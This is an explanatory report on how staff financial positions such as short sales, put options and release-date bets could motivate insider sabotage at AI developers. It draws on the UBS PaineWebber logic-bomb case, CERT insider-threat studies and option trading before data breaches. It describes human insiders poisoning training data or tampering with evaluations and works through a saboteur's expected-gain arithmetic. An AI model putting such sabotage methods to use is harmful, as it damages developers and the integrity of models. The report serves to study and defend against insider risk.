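# Insider sabotage at AI developers: staff financial interests and the controls against it

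## How a financial position could motivate sabotage

Insider sabotage is deliberate damage to an organisation's systems, products or work by someone with authorised access. Companies that train large artificial intelligence models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are exposed to it because many of their staff can reach the code, data and models on which the business depends. These companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, so that employees benefit when the company does well. But an employee who has bet against the company, or on the delay of one of its products, would profit from a setback and may be able to cause one.

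An adverse position is any financial interest that gains value when the holder's employer is harmed. How much danger such positions create at AI developers is uncertain. In no known public case has an employee of an AI developer sabotaged the company to profit from its fall. Concern is based on reasoning about incentives, cases from other industries, and incidents at AI developers that only partly resemble such sabotage.

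### Sabotage and the offences next to it

An insider here is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information, such as an employee, contractor or intern. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guidance page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also includes people who once had access and people who merely know a good deal about the organisation. The narrower definition suits the question of financial motive better, because access would let a person cause the loss they have bet on.

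Definitions of sabotage differ too. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), a US industry group, limits it to destroying electronic or physical property with intent to harm the organisation or someone in it. That is too narrow for an AI developer, where an employee could falsify a test result without destroying anything. CISA includes any deliberate action to harm physical or virtual infrastructure, such as ignoring maintenance procedures or deleting code.

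The file that holds a finished model can illustrate how sabotage differs from neighbouring offences. An employee who deletes or corrupts the file commits sabotage. One who copies it to start a company commits theft, and one who copies it for a foreign intelligence service commits espionage. An employee who gives it to the public, perhaps believing it should be public, has leaked it. *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (Theis, 2020), a presentation from Carnegie Mellon University's insider threat centre, describes unauthorised disclosure in roughly those terms. An employee who overwrites the file by mistake has had an accident. CISA separates accidents from negligence, where the person knows the security rules and ignores them, but a negligent employee does not intend the damage either.

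An employee who learns that a product will be late and bets on the delay misuses confidential information, but it is sabotage if the employee places the bet and then causes the delay. The trading records could look identical in both cases.

### What an insider could damage

Most of an AI developer's value lies in a few things that its technical staff work on daily. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and spoiling one wastes the computing time and the weeks spent on it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how a rogue employee might undermine later runs by poisoning the data from which models learn, corrupting the training code, or tampering with evaluations, the tests of what a model can do and whether it is safe. Such damage, the guide adds,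 could compound from one generation of models to the next and be hard to detect. The weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are also a target. The guide focuses mainly on the risk that someone will steal them by copying them, but altering or erasing them would be sabotage.

Damage to any of these can also delay a release, which creates a possible financial motive because people outside the company bet on release dates. Developers use new models internally before they announce them. Delaney and colleagues put that period at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and six weeks for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company used internally from 24 February 2026 and made public on 7 April. During that period, staff know that the model exists and have some idea when it will be released, and a few of them can change the date.

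The same guide sorts the evidence about insiders under means, motive and opportunity. It lists personal grievance, ideology, and espionage or sabotage for a foreign adversary as motives. For evidence on motive, it recommends that companies report their background checks, records of security violations and procedures for flagging worrying behaviour. Neither list includes what an employee owns or has bet on.

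### Which positions pay when the employer suffers

A share is part of the ownership of a company and loses value when the company's prospects worsen, so an employee who holds shares in their employer loses money when the employer is harmed. Employers usually hand over granted shares in instalments over several years, a schedule known as vesting, and an employee who leaves early normally forfeits any unvested shares. Unvested shares therefore discourage sabotage both because they would fall in value and because an employee dismissed for it would lose them entirely.

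A short sale, unlike owning shares, makes money when the price falls, so an employee who has shorted the employer's shares could profit from harming the company. The seller borrows shares, sells them, and later buys the same number back to return to the lender. If the price has dropped in the meantime, the seller keeps the difference. If it has risen, the seller takes a loss, which has no upper limit.

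A put option avoids that open-ended risk. It gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a set date. The right to sell at $100 is worth $10 on the last day if the share then trades at $90, and nothing if it trades at $105. The most the holder can lose is what they paid for the option, which makes puts attractive to anyone who expects a sudden drop. A systems administrator at the brokerage UBS PaineWebber bought puts before malicious code he had planted went off in 2002. An employee who holds puts on their employer's shares profits from harming the company only if the share price falls far enough before the options expire.

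An event contract is a prediction-market bet that pays a fixed sum, often $1, if a stated event happens, so its payout does not depend on a share price. Suppose a $1 contract on "no release before July" costs 20 cents. It returns five times the stake if the release slips past that date, even if the company's value does not change. The holder profits only from the particular harm the contract names, but that harm can be small. Prediction markets also let people bet against developers whose shares are not listed on an exchange, as do contracts that track the estimated value of an unlisted company.

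A stake in a rival is the least direct of these positions. It pays only if the rival gains from the employer's trouble, and a setback at one AI developer might equally scare investors away from all of them. Such a stake can also be innocent, as when an engineer moves from one developer to another and keeps the shares that vested in the old job. For most holders, the link between sabotage and a rise in the rival's value is probably too weak to rely on, but it is stronger for someone with a large holding in a small direct competitor.

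*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) observed that a company's in-house market on whether a product will be released successfully may give staff a reason to sabotage the product. The paper studied scoring rules, which pay people for forecasts, particularly proper scoring rules, under which an honest forecast earns the most on average.

A payment rule that rewards honest forecasts can still give an employee a reason to want a product to fail. The quadratic rule is a textbook example. If an employee reports a probability r that the product will be released, the rule pays 1 − (1 − r)² if it is released and 1 − r² if it is not. An employee who honestly thinks release unlikely and reports r = 0.2 gets 0.36 if the product is released and 0.96 if it is not, and so has a reason to want failure. Adding a flat bonus of 1 on release fixes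 this particular rule. The payments become 1.36 and 0.96, and the employee still has no reason to lie because the bonus does not depend on r.

Shi and colleagues call a mechanism principal-aligned if it gives participants no incentive to take actions that hurt the organiser. They show that, in the worst case, a principal-aligned mechanism with n participants costs the organiser on the order of n times as much as one without that property.

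Some bets on one's own work are harmless. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023), which reviews this literature, gives working to speed up a software release as an example of a desirable action, and a bet on an early release would reward that work. The danger depends on which side of the bet the employee takes and how much influence the employee has. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) models two players who first trade and then take actions that help decide the outcome, and it allows for people who have influence but never trade. A developer's release is similar, because many people affect the date and probably few of them hold a contract on it.

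### Three kinds of holder

Employee shares work roughly like the flat bonus in the prediction market, since both pay when the company succeeds. Whether the shares are enough to remove a motive for sabotage depends on what else the employee holds. Suppose three employees each own $1 million of their employer's stock, as 10,000 shares at $100. They differ only in how many put options they hold, each of which gives the right to sell one share at $100. The price then falls to $90.

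| Employee | Puts held | Gain on puts | Loss on shares | Net effect of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhedged | 0 | $0 | $100,000 | −$100,000 |
| Fully hedged | 10,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Net short | 30,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | +$200,000 |

The table excludes the cost of the puts. A hedge is a position that offsets losses on shares the holder already has, and a full hedge leaves the holder indifferent to a fall in the share price. A holder hedged with puts would still gain from a rise, but a short sale of the same 10,000 shares would cancel that gain too. A holder is net short if they would gain more from a fall than their own shares would lose.

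Someone whose savings are nearly all in one employer's shares has ordinary reasons to hedge that don't involve betting against the company, and a fully hedged employee makes nothing from sabotage. But the hedge removes a deterrent. Suppose all three employees have a grudge against their manager. The unhedged employee would lose $100,000 by taking revenge that knocks 10% off the share price. The fully hedged employee would lose no money by doing the same, but would still risk detection. Only the net short employee would have a reason to sabotage the company without a grudge.

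US securities law makes nearly the same distinction, but only for a small group of people. Section 16(c) of the Securities Exchange Act (current text on FindLaw) forbids a company's directors, officers and largest shareholders from selling shares in it that they do not own. Rule 16c-4 exempts puts that cover no more shares than the person otherwise owns (FindLaw, *§ 17.240.16c–4 Derivative securities*). The exemption would cover an officer in the fully hedged employee's position but not one with 30,000 puts. The prohibition does not name ordinary employees, who make up most of the people working directly on a training run at an AI developer.

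The law arose partly in response to an insider who was net short his own company's stock. Albert Wiggin headed the Chase bank from 1921 to 1933, and Business Law Today's *Repeal or Amend Section 16(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934* recounts how he sold the bank's shares short and took the profit through private companies he had set up. Ferdinand Pecora, who led the Senate investigation that exposed him, later said that such abuses were the reason for drafting section 16. Wiggin's conduct shows that a senior insider will sometimes bet against his own employer, but it was self-dealing, and the account does not suggest that he damaged the bank to make the bet pay.

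Hedging by ordinary staff is regulated more lightly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule *Disclosure of Hedging by Employees, Officers and Directors* requires companies to describe any policy they have on whether these people may hedge. The law firm Reed Smith (2019) explains that the rule is meant to tell shareholders whether staff may make trades that weaken the tie between their own interests and the shareholders'. A company may permit such trades or have no policy on them. The rule applies only to companies with registered securities that file proxy material for the election of directors, according to the SEC's guide to it, so a private developer will generally fall outside it.

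### The expected gain

Being net short gives a person some reason to want the employer harmed. Whether the reason is strong enough to act on is a matter of arithmetic, and a simple model helps:

expected gain = q(Y − dE) − C − pL

Here q is the chance that the harm moves the price in time, Y is what the position then pays out, and C is what the position costs. The saboteur's own shares are worth E and fall by a fraction d, so the loss on them is dE. p is the chance that the saboteur is caught, and L is the saboteur's loss if caught, made up of the job, unvested shares, legal penalties and future earnings.

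This example uses invented numbers for the net short employee from the table. The puts cost C = $50,000 and pay Y = $300,000. The loss on the shares is dE = $100,000, and the loss from being caught is L = $2 million.

If q is 0.3, the expected gain before punishment is 0.3 × $200,000 − $50,000, or $10,000. Dividing this by L gives 0.5%, the highest chance of detection at which the plan is still worthwhile. An employee who thought there was even a 1% chance of being caught would do better to leave the training run alone. If q is 0.8, the expected gain before punishment is $110,000 and the threshold is 5.5%. If q is below 0.25, the plan loses money on average even if detection is impossible, because the average payout on the puts, less the average loss on the shares, does not cover the puts' $50,000 cost.

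These low thresholds are mildly reassuring, but they come from invented figures, so the model's structure is more informative than its output.

Doubling the employee's shareholding to $2 million would make the plan unprofitable at q = 0.3, with an expected loss of $20,000 before punishment. But the employee can respond by doubling the number of puts. With the original shareholding, 60,000 puts at twice the cost bring the gain to $50,000 and the threshold to 2.5%. The employer decides how many shares to grant, but the employee can place as large a bet as they can afford and the market will sell. Share-based pay is therefore a weak defence against someone free to trade, and limits on trading affect Y more directly.

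Someone who bought the puts innocently, perhaps because they believed the company was overvalued, can later be more tempted to commit sabotage than someone who has yet to buy them. The holder has already spent the $50,000, so if the puts would otherwise expire worthless, C drops out of the decision and the thresholds rise to 3% at q = 0.3 and 8% at q = 0.8.

The saboteur also faces a trade-off between the chance that the sabotage pays off and the chance of being caught. Damage must be noticed to move a share price, and damage serious enough to do that is likely to prompt an investigation. Event contracts ease this trade-off because a delay can settle the bet without anyone outside the company learning what caused it. Access controls lower the chance of success by making the damage harder to do, and monitoring raises the chance of being caught.

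The formula leaves out several motives. Grievance is the most important. Theis lists revenge for a perceived injustice as the typical motivation for computer sabotage, and lists financial gain under fraud instead. Ideology, like grievance, can lead an employee to cause harm even at a financial loss. A coerced employee acts to avoid a threat and may hold no financial position. CISA also warns of outsiders who recruit insiders. An outside trader could hold the puts and pay the employee a fee, an arrangement that rules on staff trading would not reveal.

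Finally, people act on what they believe the odds are. Suppose the employee with q = 0.3 thinks the chance of detection is 0.1% when it is really 20%. They would expect the plan to gain them $8,000, but its actual expected value is a loss of $390,000. Monitoring that staff don't know about may catch this employee afterwards, but it won't deter them.

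## The UBS PaineWebber case: sabotage paired with put options

In March 2002 malicious code deleted files across the network of UBS PaineWebber, a US brokerage. Roger Duronio, a systems administrator who had resigned ten days earlier, had planted the code and then bought put options on the brokerage's Swiss parent, UBS AG. A jury convicted him of computer fraud and securities fraud. The case fully qualifies as insider sabotage because he used his authorised access to damage his employer's systems. The trial also produced a detailed account of how he tried to profit from the damage.

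### The bonus, the code and the puts

Duronio's salary was $125,000, and his bonus could reach $50,000. Gaudin (2006), in *Ex-Boss Describes Sys Admin's Anger During PaineWebber Sabotage Trial*, reported the testimony of Duronio's manager, Rajeev Khanna. Duronio had complained of cash-flow trouble in 2000, and Khanna had got him a $10,000 raise. By the autumn of 2001, the money for bonuses had shrunk. Duronio managed a few people and had sat in on some of the conversations about cutting their bonuses.

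Prosecutors alleged that he began building a logic bomb, malicious code that lies dormant until a set time or event, at about the same time. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Disgruntled UBS PaineWebber Employee Charged with Allegedly Unleashing “Logic Bomb”* (2002), the indictment alleged that he built it between about November 2001 and February 2002. His job gave him access to the entire network, including from his home computer.

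On 22 February 2002, Duronio learned that his bonus was $32,500. He told Khanna he would leave unless he got a written contract for $175,000 a year by the end of the day. Khanna tried to get him one but failed, and found Duronio's belongings already packed in a box. By then the code was on the company's servers, set to run at 9:30 a.m. on Monday 4 March.

Duronio went straight from the office to his broker, Gerard Speziale. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former UBS Computer Systems Manager Gets 97 Months for Unleashing “Logic Bomb”* (2006) reports that Speziale recalled Duronio saying, "God knows what I can do to get even." Speziale conceded under cross-examination that he was not quoting Duronio word for word, according to Network Computing's *Defense* (2006).

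Duronio had bought shares before but never a put. *UBS Trial* (Gaudin, 2006) reports that a Secret Service agent who went through his accounts testified that he bought 330 puts for $23,025 between 5 February and 1 March. About 96% were on UBS and the rest on companies such as Merrill Lynch and Citigroup. The indictment counted only the UBS contracts, 318 puts bought for about $21,762 and all expiring on 15 March. He paid for the puts by cashing out a retirement account that he shared with his wife.

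InformationWeek's *Prosecutors*, a report of the government's closing argument, gives the size of each later purchase and how long before the attack he made it. The dates below are counted back from the attack in trading days, and the first row is the 330 minus those later purchases.

| Date in 2002 | Puts bought | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 21 February | about 3 | Duronio still employed |
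| 22 February | 20 | Bonus paid, Duronio resigns |
| 28 February | 120 | |
| 1 March | 187 | Last trading day before the attack |

He therefore placed more than 90% of the bet in the last two trading days, and almost all of it after leaving the company.

### The damage and the share price

Accounts differ on how many machines the code affected. The Department of Justice said it affected over 1,000 of roughly 1,500 networked computers in branch offices. Gaudin (2006) reported in *Defense Hammers at Investigator in UBS Computer Sabotage Trial* that it affected about 2,000 servers, some of which stayed down for two to three weeks.

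The number of people affected is also uncertain. The NZ Herald reported that for more than a day, about 17,000 brokers could not trade. In her report on Khanna's testimony, Gaudin counted about 8,000 brokers who could not trade and 9,000 other workers who could not use their desktop computers. Those groups add up to 17,000, so the Herald's figure probably combines them by mistake.

UBS at first described a much milder attack, with a company spokesman saying in 2002 that redundancies in the system had prevented any interruption of business, according to CBS News' *'Logic Bomb' Dropped On Brokerage*. The US attorney, Christopher Christie, similarly said that year that the attack had failed to disrupt work seriously, according to Hanley's *Computer Programmer Faces U.S. Fraud Charge in Virus Attack* (2002). When the trial opened in 2006, UBS asked the judge to keep it secret to avoid embarrassment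 and injury to the bank, but the judge refused, according to The Register's *UBS hack attack* (2006). The company put its clean-up costs at $3.1 million but never disclosed what it lost in business.

This reticence matters to the bet, because investors cannot react to damage they have not heard about. UBS's share price held steady after 4 March, and Duronio lost the whole $23,000.

### The verdict and the securities charge

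Duronio denied planting the code. His lawyer, Chris Adams, argued that UBS's security was so weak that someone else could have used Duronio's account. At various points he suggested that hackers, another administrator or a security test gone wrong had caused the damage, and in closing he accused investigators of planting evidence. The prosecution had evidence of connections from Duronio's home to the company's servers when someone planted or altered the code. Agents had also found parts of the code on two of his home computers and on a printout on his bedroom dresser. But the printout had a fingerprint that did not belong to Duronio or to the two agents who had handled it.

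On 19 July 2006, the fourth day of deliberations, the jury found him guilty of one count of securities fraud and one of computer fraud. It acquitted him of two counts of mail fraud. Juries do not give reasons, so it is hard to tell from the acquittals which parts of the case the jurors doubted.

The Department of Justice explained that the securities count rested on Duronio's buying the puts in the belief that the damage he was about to inflict would drive the price down. Buying puts on a former employer, or expecting its shares to fall, is not in itself a crime. The Register's *Sysadmin accused of Paine Webber computer sabotage* (2002) described the charge as trying to manipulate the parent company's share price. Whoever sold him the puts had accepted the ordinary risk that UBS shares would fall, without knowing that he had arranged sabotage he expected to push them down.

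The jury convicted Duronio even though the share price had not moved and he had lost the money he had bet, so the charge did not require the plan to work. It also did not matter that he had resigned before buying most of the puts. The case differed from ordinary insider trading because Duronio had created the bad news he was betting on.

In December 2006 the judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison, the top of an advisory range that began at 78 months, and ordered him to pay UBS PaineWebber $3.1 million in restitution.

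### Was it a good bet?

The expected-gain formula weighs the chance and size of a payout against the cost of the position and the risk of punishment. Duronio's 318 UBS puts each covered 100 shares, or 31,800 in total, and cost him about 68 cents per share. He would have received $31,800 for every dollar that the share price ended below the price fixed in the options. To break even, he needed the share price to end an average of 68 cents below the fixed price. To recover the missing $17,500 of bonus as well, he needed about $1.23.

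The attack was badly suited to reaching even these seemingly modest targets. PaineWebber was one subsidiary of a large international bank, and a $3.1 million repair bill was trivial to the group. The puts also expired only 11 days after the code went off. Options with little time left are cheaper, so Duronio's money bought more of them, but any bad news had to reach investors and move the price before 15 March. One broker testified that he had warned Duronio the strategy was risky and potentially disastrous. The same plan would have had better odds against a company whose value depended on a single product.

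He was likely to be caught because he traded through brokers who knew him and remembered the conversations, had no history of buying puts, and made his largest purchase on the last trading day before the attack. But he had already quit, so the fear of losing his job, one of the usual deterrents, no longer applied.

If the attack had been certain to leave the shares $10 below the price fixed in the options, the puts would have paid $318,000, a profit of about $296,000. Even then, the plan would have lost money on average if the chance of being caught was above 9.6%, counting only the $3.1 million restitution order as a penalty. Duronio could probably never have paid that much, so the calculation overstates his financial loss, but it also leaves out the eight years in prison he faced at age 64.

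Duronio seems not to have reasoned this way. Mauro Wolfe, the lead prosecutor, told the jury that Duronio thought he was "betting on a sure thing" and had created the perfect crime. If Wolfe was right, heavier penalties would have done little to deter Duronio, because he did not expect to face them.

### Grievance or profit

Christie blamed "misplaced vengeance and greed", and Wolfe described a two-part plan, with revenge first and profit second. The chronology mostly supports that order. According to the government, Duronio began building the code in November, about three months before he bought his first put, and he bought nearly all the puts after the quarrel over his bonus. He also spent more on the puts than the $17,500 shortfall in his bonus, which made them a risky way to recover lost income.

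Duronio may have planned to profit from the start and still bought the puts late, because puts with the same expiry date would cost less closer to the attack. He also had money troubles. The Secret Service agent testified that Duronio had recently made two payments of about $18,000 each for his son's university tuition. In the government's opening statement, reported in *Nightmare On Wall Street*, a prosecutor told the jury that Duronio meant to attack UBS if he did not get the full bonus, and that he expected the attack to bring him "the biggest payday of his life".

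Duronio most likely attacked UBS over a grievance about money and bought the puts as an addition. He would probably have attacked without them, although nobody can know. The case is good evidence that an insider who already intends sabotage may look for a way to profit from it, but much weaker evidence for the more worrying possibility that a bet could turn a contented employee into a saboteur.

### Where a control might have stopped him

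UBS PaineWebber did not check Duronio's background when he moved from contractor to full-time employee in 1999, according to Insurance & Technology's *The Case for Background Checks*. He had convictions for burglary and aggravated assault from the 1960s, drug charges from 1978 and 1980 that did not lead to convictions, and a drunken-driving case from the 1990s. An investigation firm later found most of this in public records within four days and said such a search would cost about $500. Bank Systems & Technology's *Are Background Checks Necessary For IT Workers?* concluded that a check could have prevented the incident.

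That is probably too strong. Duronio's convictions were more than 30 years old when UBS hired him, and Khanna had rated his work satisfactory. Insurance & Technology also cites a finding that 30% of insiders who attack their employers' systems have criminal records, so a check would find no record for the other 70%. A check might still have kept Duronio out of a job that gave him the company's highest level of computer clearance, which only about 40 of its more than 20,000 employees had.

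Removing his access when he resigned would have come too late, because the code was already on the servers. UBS would have had to search for what he had left behind, and it had ten days to do so. When an administrator leaves in anger, with his desk already packed, the employer has good reason to examine every recent change made from his account. Prompt removal does help against a leaver who logs back in, and it also has legal consequences. *Notice of Appeal*, from the US law firm Cozen O'Connor, describes a recent ruling by the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey. The court held that a former employee's authorisation to use a workplace computer system lasts until the employer takes some step to withdraw it. If the employer takes no such step, a later login may not be a crime under the main federal computer-fraud statute.

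Code review was the control most likely to have stopped Duronio. Network Computing's *Verdict's In* (2006) quotes a security consultant who recommended that a second administrator approve any code before it goes live, which is a form of two-person rule. Duronio would then have needed an accomplice or a careless reviewer. The rule works only if the system enforces it, because an administrator with unrestricted access may otherwise be able to skip the review. If Adams described the UBS network correctly, the company was in a poor position to enforce such a rule. He told the jury that everyone with top-level access shared one password and that nobody could tell from the logs which of them had given a command. The government's forensic expert, however, called the company's security strong.

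Rules requiring staff to get approval for personal trades would not have covered most of Duronio's put purchases. Such rules normally stop applying when someone leaves, and he bought only about three of his 330 puts before he resigned. To catch the rest, the company would have needed a rule that still applied after he left, or a warning from the brokers who took his orders.

Such a warning could have come from inside the company. Speziale, who handled some of the purchases and heard Duronio talk of getting even, was a financial adviser at UBS, according to Network Computing. He knew that Duronio was betting on a collapse in the share price within days, and others at the company knew that Duronio, an administrator with access to the entire network, had walked out in a rage.

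## What recorded cases and market studies say about motive

Duronio had a grievance and also stood to profit from a bet, so his case cannot show how often money alone leads insiders to sabotage their employers. Studies of past saboteurs point overwhelmingly to revenge as the motive, but the researchers left out cases in which the insider acted mainly for money. Studies of option markets suggest that some people profit from advance knowledge of a company's troubles, but do not identify them.

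### Forty-nine cases of computer sabotage

The US Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, collected about 150 cases in which insiders misused US organisations' computer systems between 1996 and 2002. In *Insider Threat Study* (2005), Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues analysed the 49 in which the insider mainly wanted to damage the organisation or harm a particular person. They found the cases through news reports, court databases and Secret Service investigations. They then used court records, investigators' files and interviews to trace each case back from the damage to when the insider first had the idea.

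| Finding | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| A specific event or series of events triggered the attack | 92% |
| The insider held, or had held, a technical post | 86% |
| Revenge was at least part of the motive | 84% |
| Someone had noticed worrying behaviour beforehand | 80% |
| The insider had already left the organisation | 59% |
| The insider still had authorised access | 43% |

Losing a job was the most common trigger, at 47%, ahead of disputes with an employer (20%) and demotions or transfers (13%). Employers had fired about half of the former staff, and most of the others had resigned. Like Duronio, these former staff no longer risked losing a job with that employer.

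Keeney and colleagues found that 85% of these insiders had not considered how severe the consequences might be for them, even though 62% had planned the harm in advance. Someone who has not considered the consequences is unlikely to weigh an expected gain against the risk of being caught, and owning more of the company's shares would probably not have restrained many of these insiders.

More than half of the insiders had several motives, and a few of the published examples have little to do with revenge. One organisation's only system administrator resigned without warning and withheld the passwords until it met his financial demands. Another employee, who was proud of his reputation, sabotaged his own project to hide that he was missing deadlines. He reformatted disks and cut cables, which brought down the company's test servers. His case is perhaps the closest of the 49 to what might happen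 at an AI developer, where an employee who had bet on a late release would also want a delay that appeared to be someone else's fault or nobody's.

### From disappointment to attack

*The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) models how sabotage develops, using the 30 cases with enough information.

The model begins with an employee whose expectations are rising. A system administrator might store personal files on the company's servers, find that nobody objects, and come to regard this as a right. Such expectations grow as the employer indulges them. Some people are more prone to this than others. Personal predisposition is the model's term for that difference, and it covers traits as varied as addiction, bullying and a history of breaking rules.

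Then something takes away the freedom or recognition the employee has come to expect. A new supervisor may start enforcing the rules, or a promotion may go to someone else. The employee becomes disgruntled and usually shows it through quarrels, absences or poor work. Managers may respond with a reprimand or a demotion. Sanctions stop some employees but make others angrier, and those employees then behave worse and receive more sanctions. Moore and colleagues therefore suggest offering support, such as counselling, as well as penalties.

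A disgruntled employee with technical skills may start preparing an attack by planting code, ruining backups or creating a secret account. Secret access makes later preparations easier to hide, which can embolden the employee to go further. If the employer dismisses the employee without finding this access, the employee can attack from outside. In the 30 cases, 75% of the insiders had created access that the organisation did not know about, and 87% had made technical preparations that it failed to detect.

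Managers who trust their staff sometimes let monitoring lapse, then find fewer warning signs and conclude that their trust was justified. Moore and colleagues call this the trust trap.

All 30 insiders studied by Moore and colleagues had a relevant predisposition and an unmet expectation. This is limited evidence of what leads to sabotage, because the categories are broad (the warning signs include poor hygiene and breaches of the dress code) and the researchers did not compare the saboteurs with employees who never attacked. Suppose one person in a company of 10,000 is planning sabotage, and 2,000 feel badly treated over pay or promotion. The saboteur is probably among the 2,000, but the other 1,999 will do nothing. The researchers warn that findings from this kind of case comparison do not generalise with any confidence.

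Money appears in the model only as a source of grievance. One of its examples is an insider whose bonus was smaller than he expected because of the company's finances, much like Duronio's complaint. The model does not describe a contented employee who damages the company because he expects to profit. Staff at an AI developer may expect their shares to be worth a great deal, and a collapse in that value could disappoint them badly even if they had not bet against the company.

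### The profit-seekers the study left out

Keeney and colleagues excluded incidents in which the insider's main motive was financial gain, so an employee who crashed a system mainly to profit from put options would not have been among the 49. We therefore cannot use the 84% figure for revenge to estimate what share of all sabotage is for profit.

The project's industry reports included the financial cases, and the first report covered 23 incidents in banking and finance. According to Moore and colleagues, motives differed by offence. Employees with money problems used their work systems to commit fraud. Those who stole information had more varied motives, including money problems, greed, revenge and the wish to impress a new employer. Technical staff who sabotaged systems did so in revenge for something that had happened at work.

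Fraud brings in money directly and a thief can sell what he steals, but a saboteur usually earns nothing unless he has bet on the damage or somebody is paying him to cause it. Sabotage for profit may have been rare partly because few insiders had a way to profit from it.

Most of the organisations in the 49 cases would have been poor targets for a bet against their shares. Of the 46 of known size, 27 had 500 employees or fewer, and companies that small seldom have listed shares, let alone traded options. Only 11% of the organisations lost more than $1 million, and about 42% lost $20,000 or less, which is too little to noticeably move the share price of a company large enough to have an active options market.

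An AI developer differs on most of these points, because one employee might do very expensive damage and people can now bet against unlisted companies. All the cases in the study date from 2002 or earlier, before ordinary investors could easily make such bets. The study's findings include no figures on what the insiders owned, but few are likely to have had shareholdings as large as many AI developers' staff have. Large shareholdings should make sabotage less attractive, unless staff have hedged them, while easier betting makes it more attractive, and the old cases cannot show which effect is stronger.

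In a 2020 presentation, Theis also treated revenge as the typical motive, which is some evidence that the pattern lasted. But the presentation came from the same university's insider threat centre, so it is not independent confirmation.

The cases also include only saboteurs who were detected, and Keeney and colleagues note that organisations may keep attacks quiet to avoid bad publicity. Saboteurs who act for money may be especially likely to escape notice. A vengeful employee has often quarrelled with managers or made threats, and so is an obvious suspect. Someone acting for money may have no known quarrel and has good reason to make the damage look like an ordinary fault. If such people exist, solved cases probably underrepresent them, but that is not evidence that they are common.

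### Option trading before data breaches

Market data can reveal suspicious bets even when investigators have not identified a suspect. In *Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches* (2019), Mitts and Talley examined whether traders buy unusual numbers of puts on companies that are about to announce a data breach. The Identity Theft Resource Center recorded 4,580 US breaches from 2010 to 2015, and Mitts and Talley matched 145 of them to listed companies. Many of these companies had too little options trading or too few comparable firms in their industry, which left 46 breaches for the main comparison and 51 for a second one.

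The study matched each breached company with others in the same narrow industry that had similar market value, assets, income and debts but had not announced a breach. It then compared the number of put contracts outstanding (open interest) and the number traded (volume). Both were higher for the breached companies in the two months before the announcement. On a logarithmic scale, the gap was 0.36 to 0.75 for open interest and 0.53 to 1.28 for volume, depending on the matching method.

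The paper's fullest estimates are 0.70 for open interest and 1.28 for volume, which it expresses as 15% and 79%. Those percentages are relative to the average logarithm, not the number of contracts. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the breached companies had about twice as many puts outstanding and about 3.6 times as many traded. The base is low, since the average logarithms correspond to only about 100 contracts outstanding and about five traded.

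Mitts and Talley also compared each company with its own past, in case investors always buy more puts on the kind of company that suffers breaches. They measured the change in put trading from a baseline period, 16 to 8 months before the announcement, to the final 8 months. Open interest at the breached companies grew by roughly 30% to 38% relative to the comparison companies, after conversion from logarithms.

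Volume rose by a similar amount relative to the comparison companies, but the paper's graphs suggest that this came mainly from a fall at those companies, which is weaker evidence that somebody was buying puts on the breached ones. The eight-month dividing line was also chosen partly because the two groups' trading seemed to diverge at about that point, which could exaggerate the effect. However, other time windows gave estimates in the same direction, and *Informed Trading Surrounding Data Breaches in Options Markets* (Piccotti and Wang, 2019) found unusual put trading that began about nine months and about three months before announcements.

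The figures count contracts and do not identify the buyers, who may have been the hackers, people the hackers had tipped off, or, as Mitts and Talley acknowledge, employees who had discovered the breach. Mitts and Talley cite research finding that hackers exploit a flaw for ten months on average before the company discovers it. This is weak evidence that the earliest trades came from outsiders rather than from staff who had learned of the problem at work.

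There is also evidence that some company insiders trade on breaches. In a study summarised by Mondaq, Lin, Sapp and colleagues looked at 258 breaches announced between 2011 and 2016 and found that insiders without an established trading programme had avoided significant losses by selling shares shortly before the news came out. *Two Recent Cases Highlight the Insider Trading Risks Associated with Cyber Breaches*, by Gesser, Windels and colleagues, describes a former manager at the credit-reporting company Equifax who settled insider-trading charges with the SEC. These are examples of misusing confidential information, and neither account suggests that the traders caused the breaches.

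Even if hackers bought many of the puts, that would not show that they broke in to profit from the bet. They may have wanted the data and added the trade later, much as Duronio seems to have added his puts to a plan for revenge. Mitts and Talley worry that trading profits could encourage attacks that would not otherwise happen, but they cannot test this with their data. They argue that such trading is worse than ordinary trading on private information because the hacker helps create the bad news, as Duronio did.

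Such a bet pays only if the bad news lowers the share price. Mitts and Talley cite a review in which 20 of 25 studies found statistically significant falls in the share prices of breached companies. Disclosed breaches therefore seem to move prices more reliably than the barely publicised attack on UBS did. However, a statistically significant fall can be too small to cover the cost of the puts.

### The Dortmund bus bombing

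One attacker is known to have caused serious harm mainly to profit from a fall in a share price, but he was an outsider. On 11 April 2017, he set off three bombs beside the team bus of Borussia Dortmund, a German football club with listed shares, injuring the player Marc Bartra and a police officer. The authorities named him only as Sergei W.

Chambers's *Borussia Dortmund bus bomber gets 14-year prison sentence* reported that the judge found the bomber had decided on the attack in October 2016 and had acted out of greed. Prosecutors said in a statement, reported by Asharq Al-Awsat, that he bought 15,000 put options on the day of the attack with a consumer loan he had signed the week before. At the trial they valued his options at about €44,000. DW's *BVB bus attacker handed 14-year sentence* (2018) reported that he allegedly stood to make more than half a million euros if the club's shares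 fell steeply. He said in his confession that he had hoped to make tens of thousands, according to the Belgian broadcaster BRF.

The reports mention no grievance against the club. This makes the case better evidence than Duronio's that a person will cause serious harm to win a bet. But Sergei W. planned the attack about six months before he bought these options, so he did not form the plan because of a position he already held. He also had no job at the club to lose. An employee with the same idea would usually have more to lose, but also better access and probably less need for violence.

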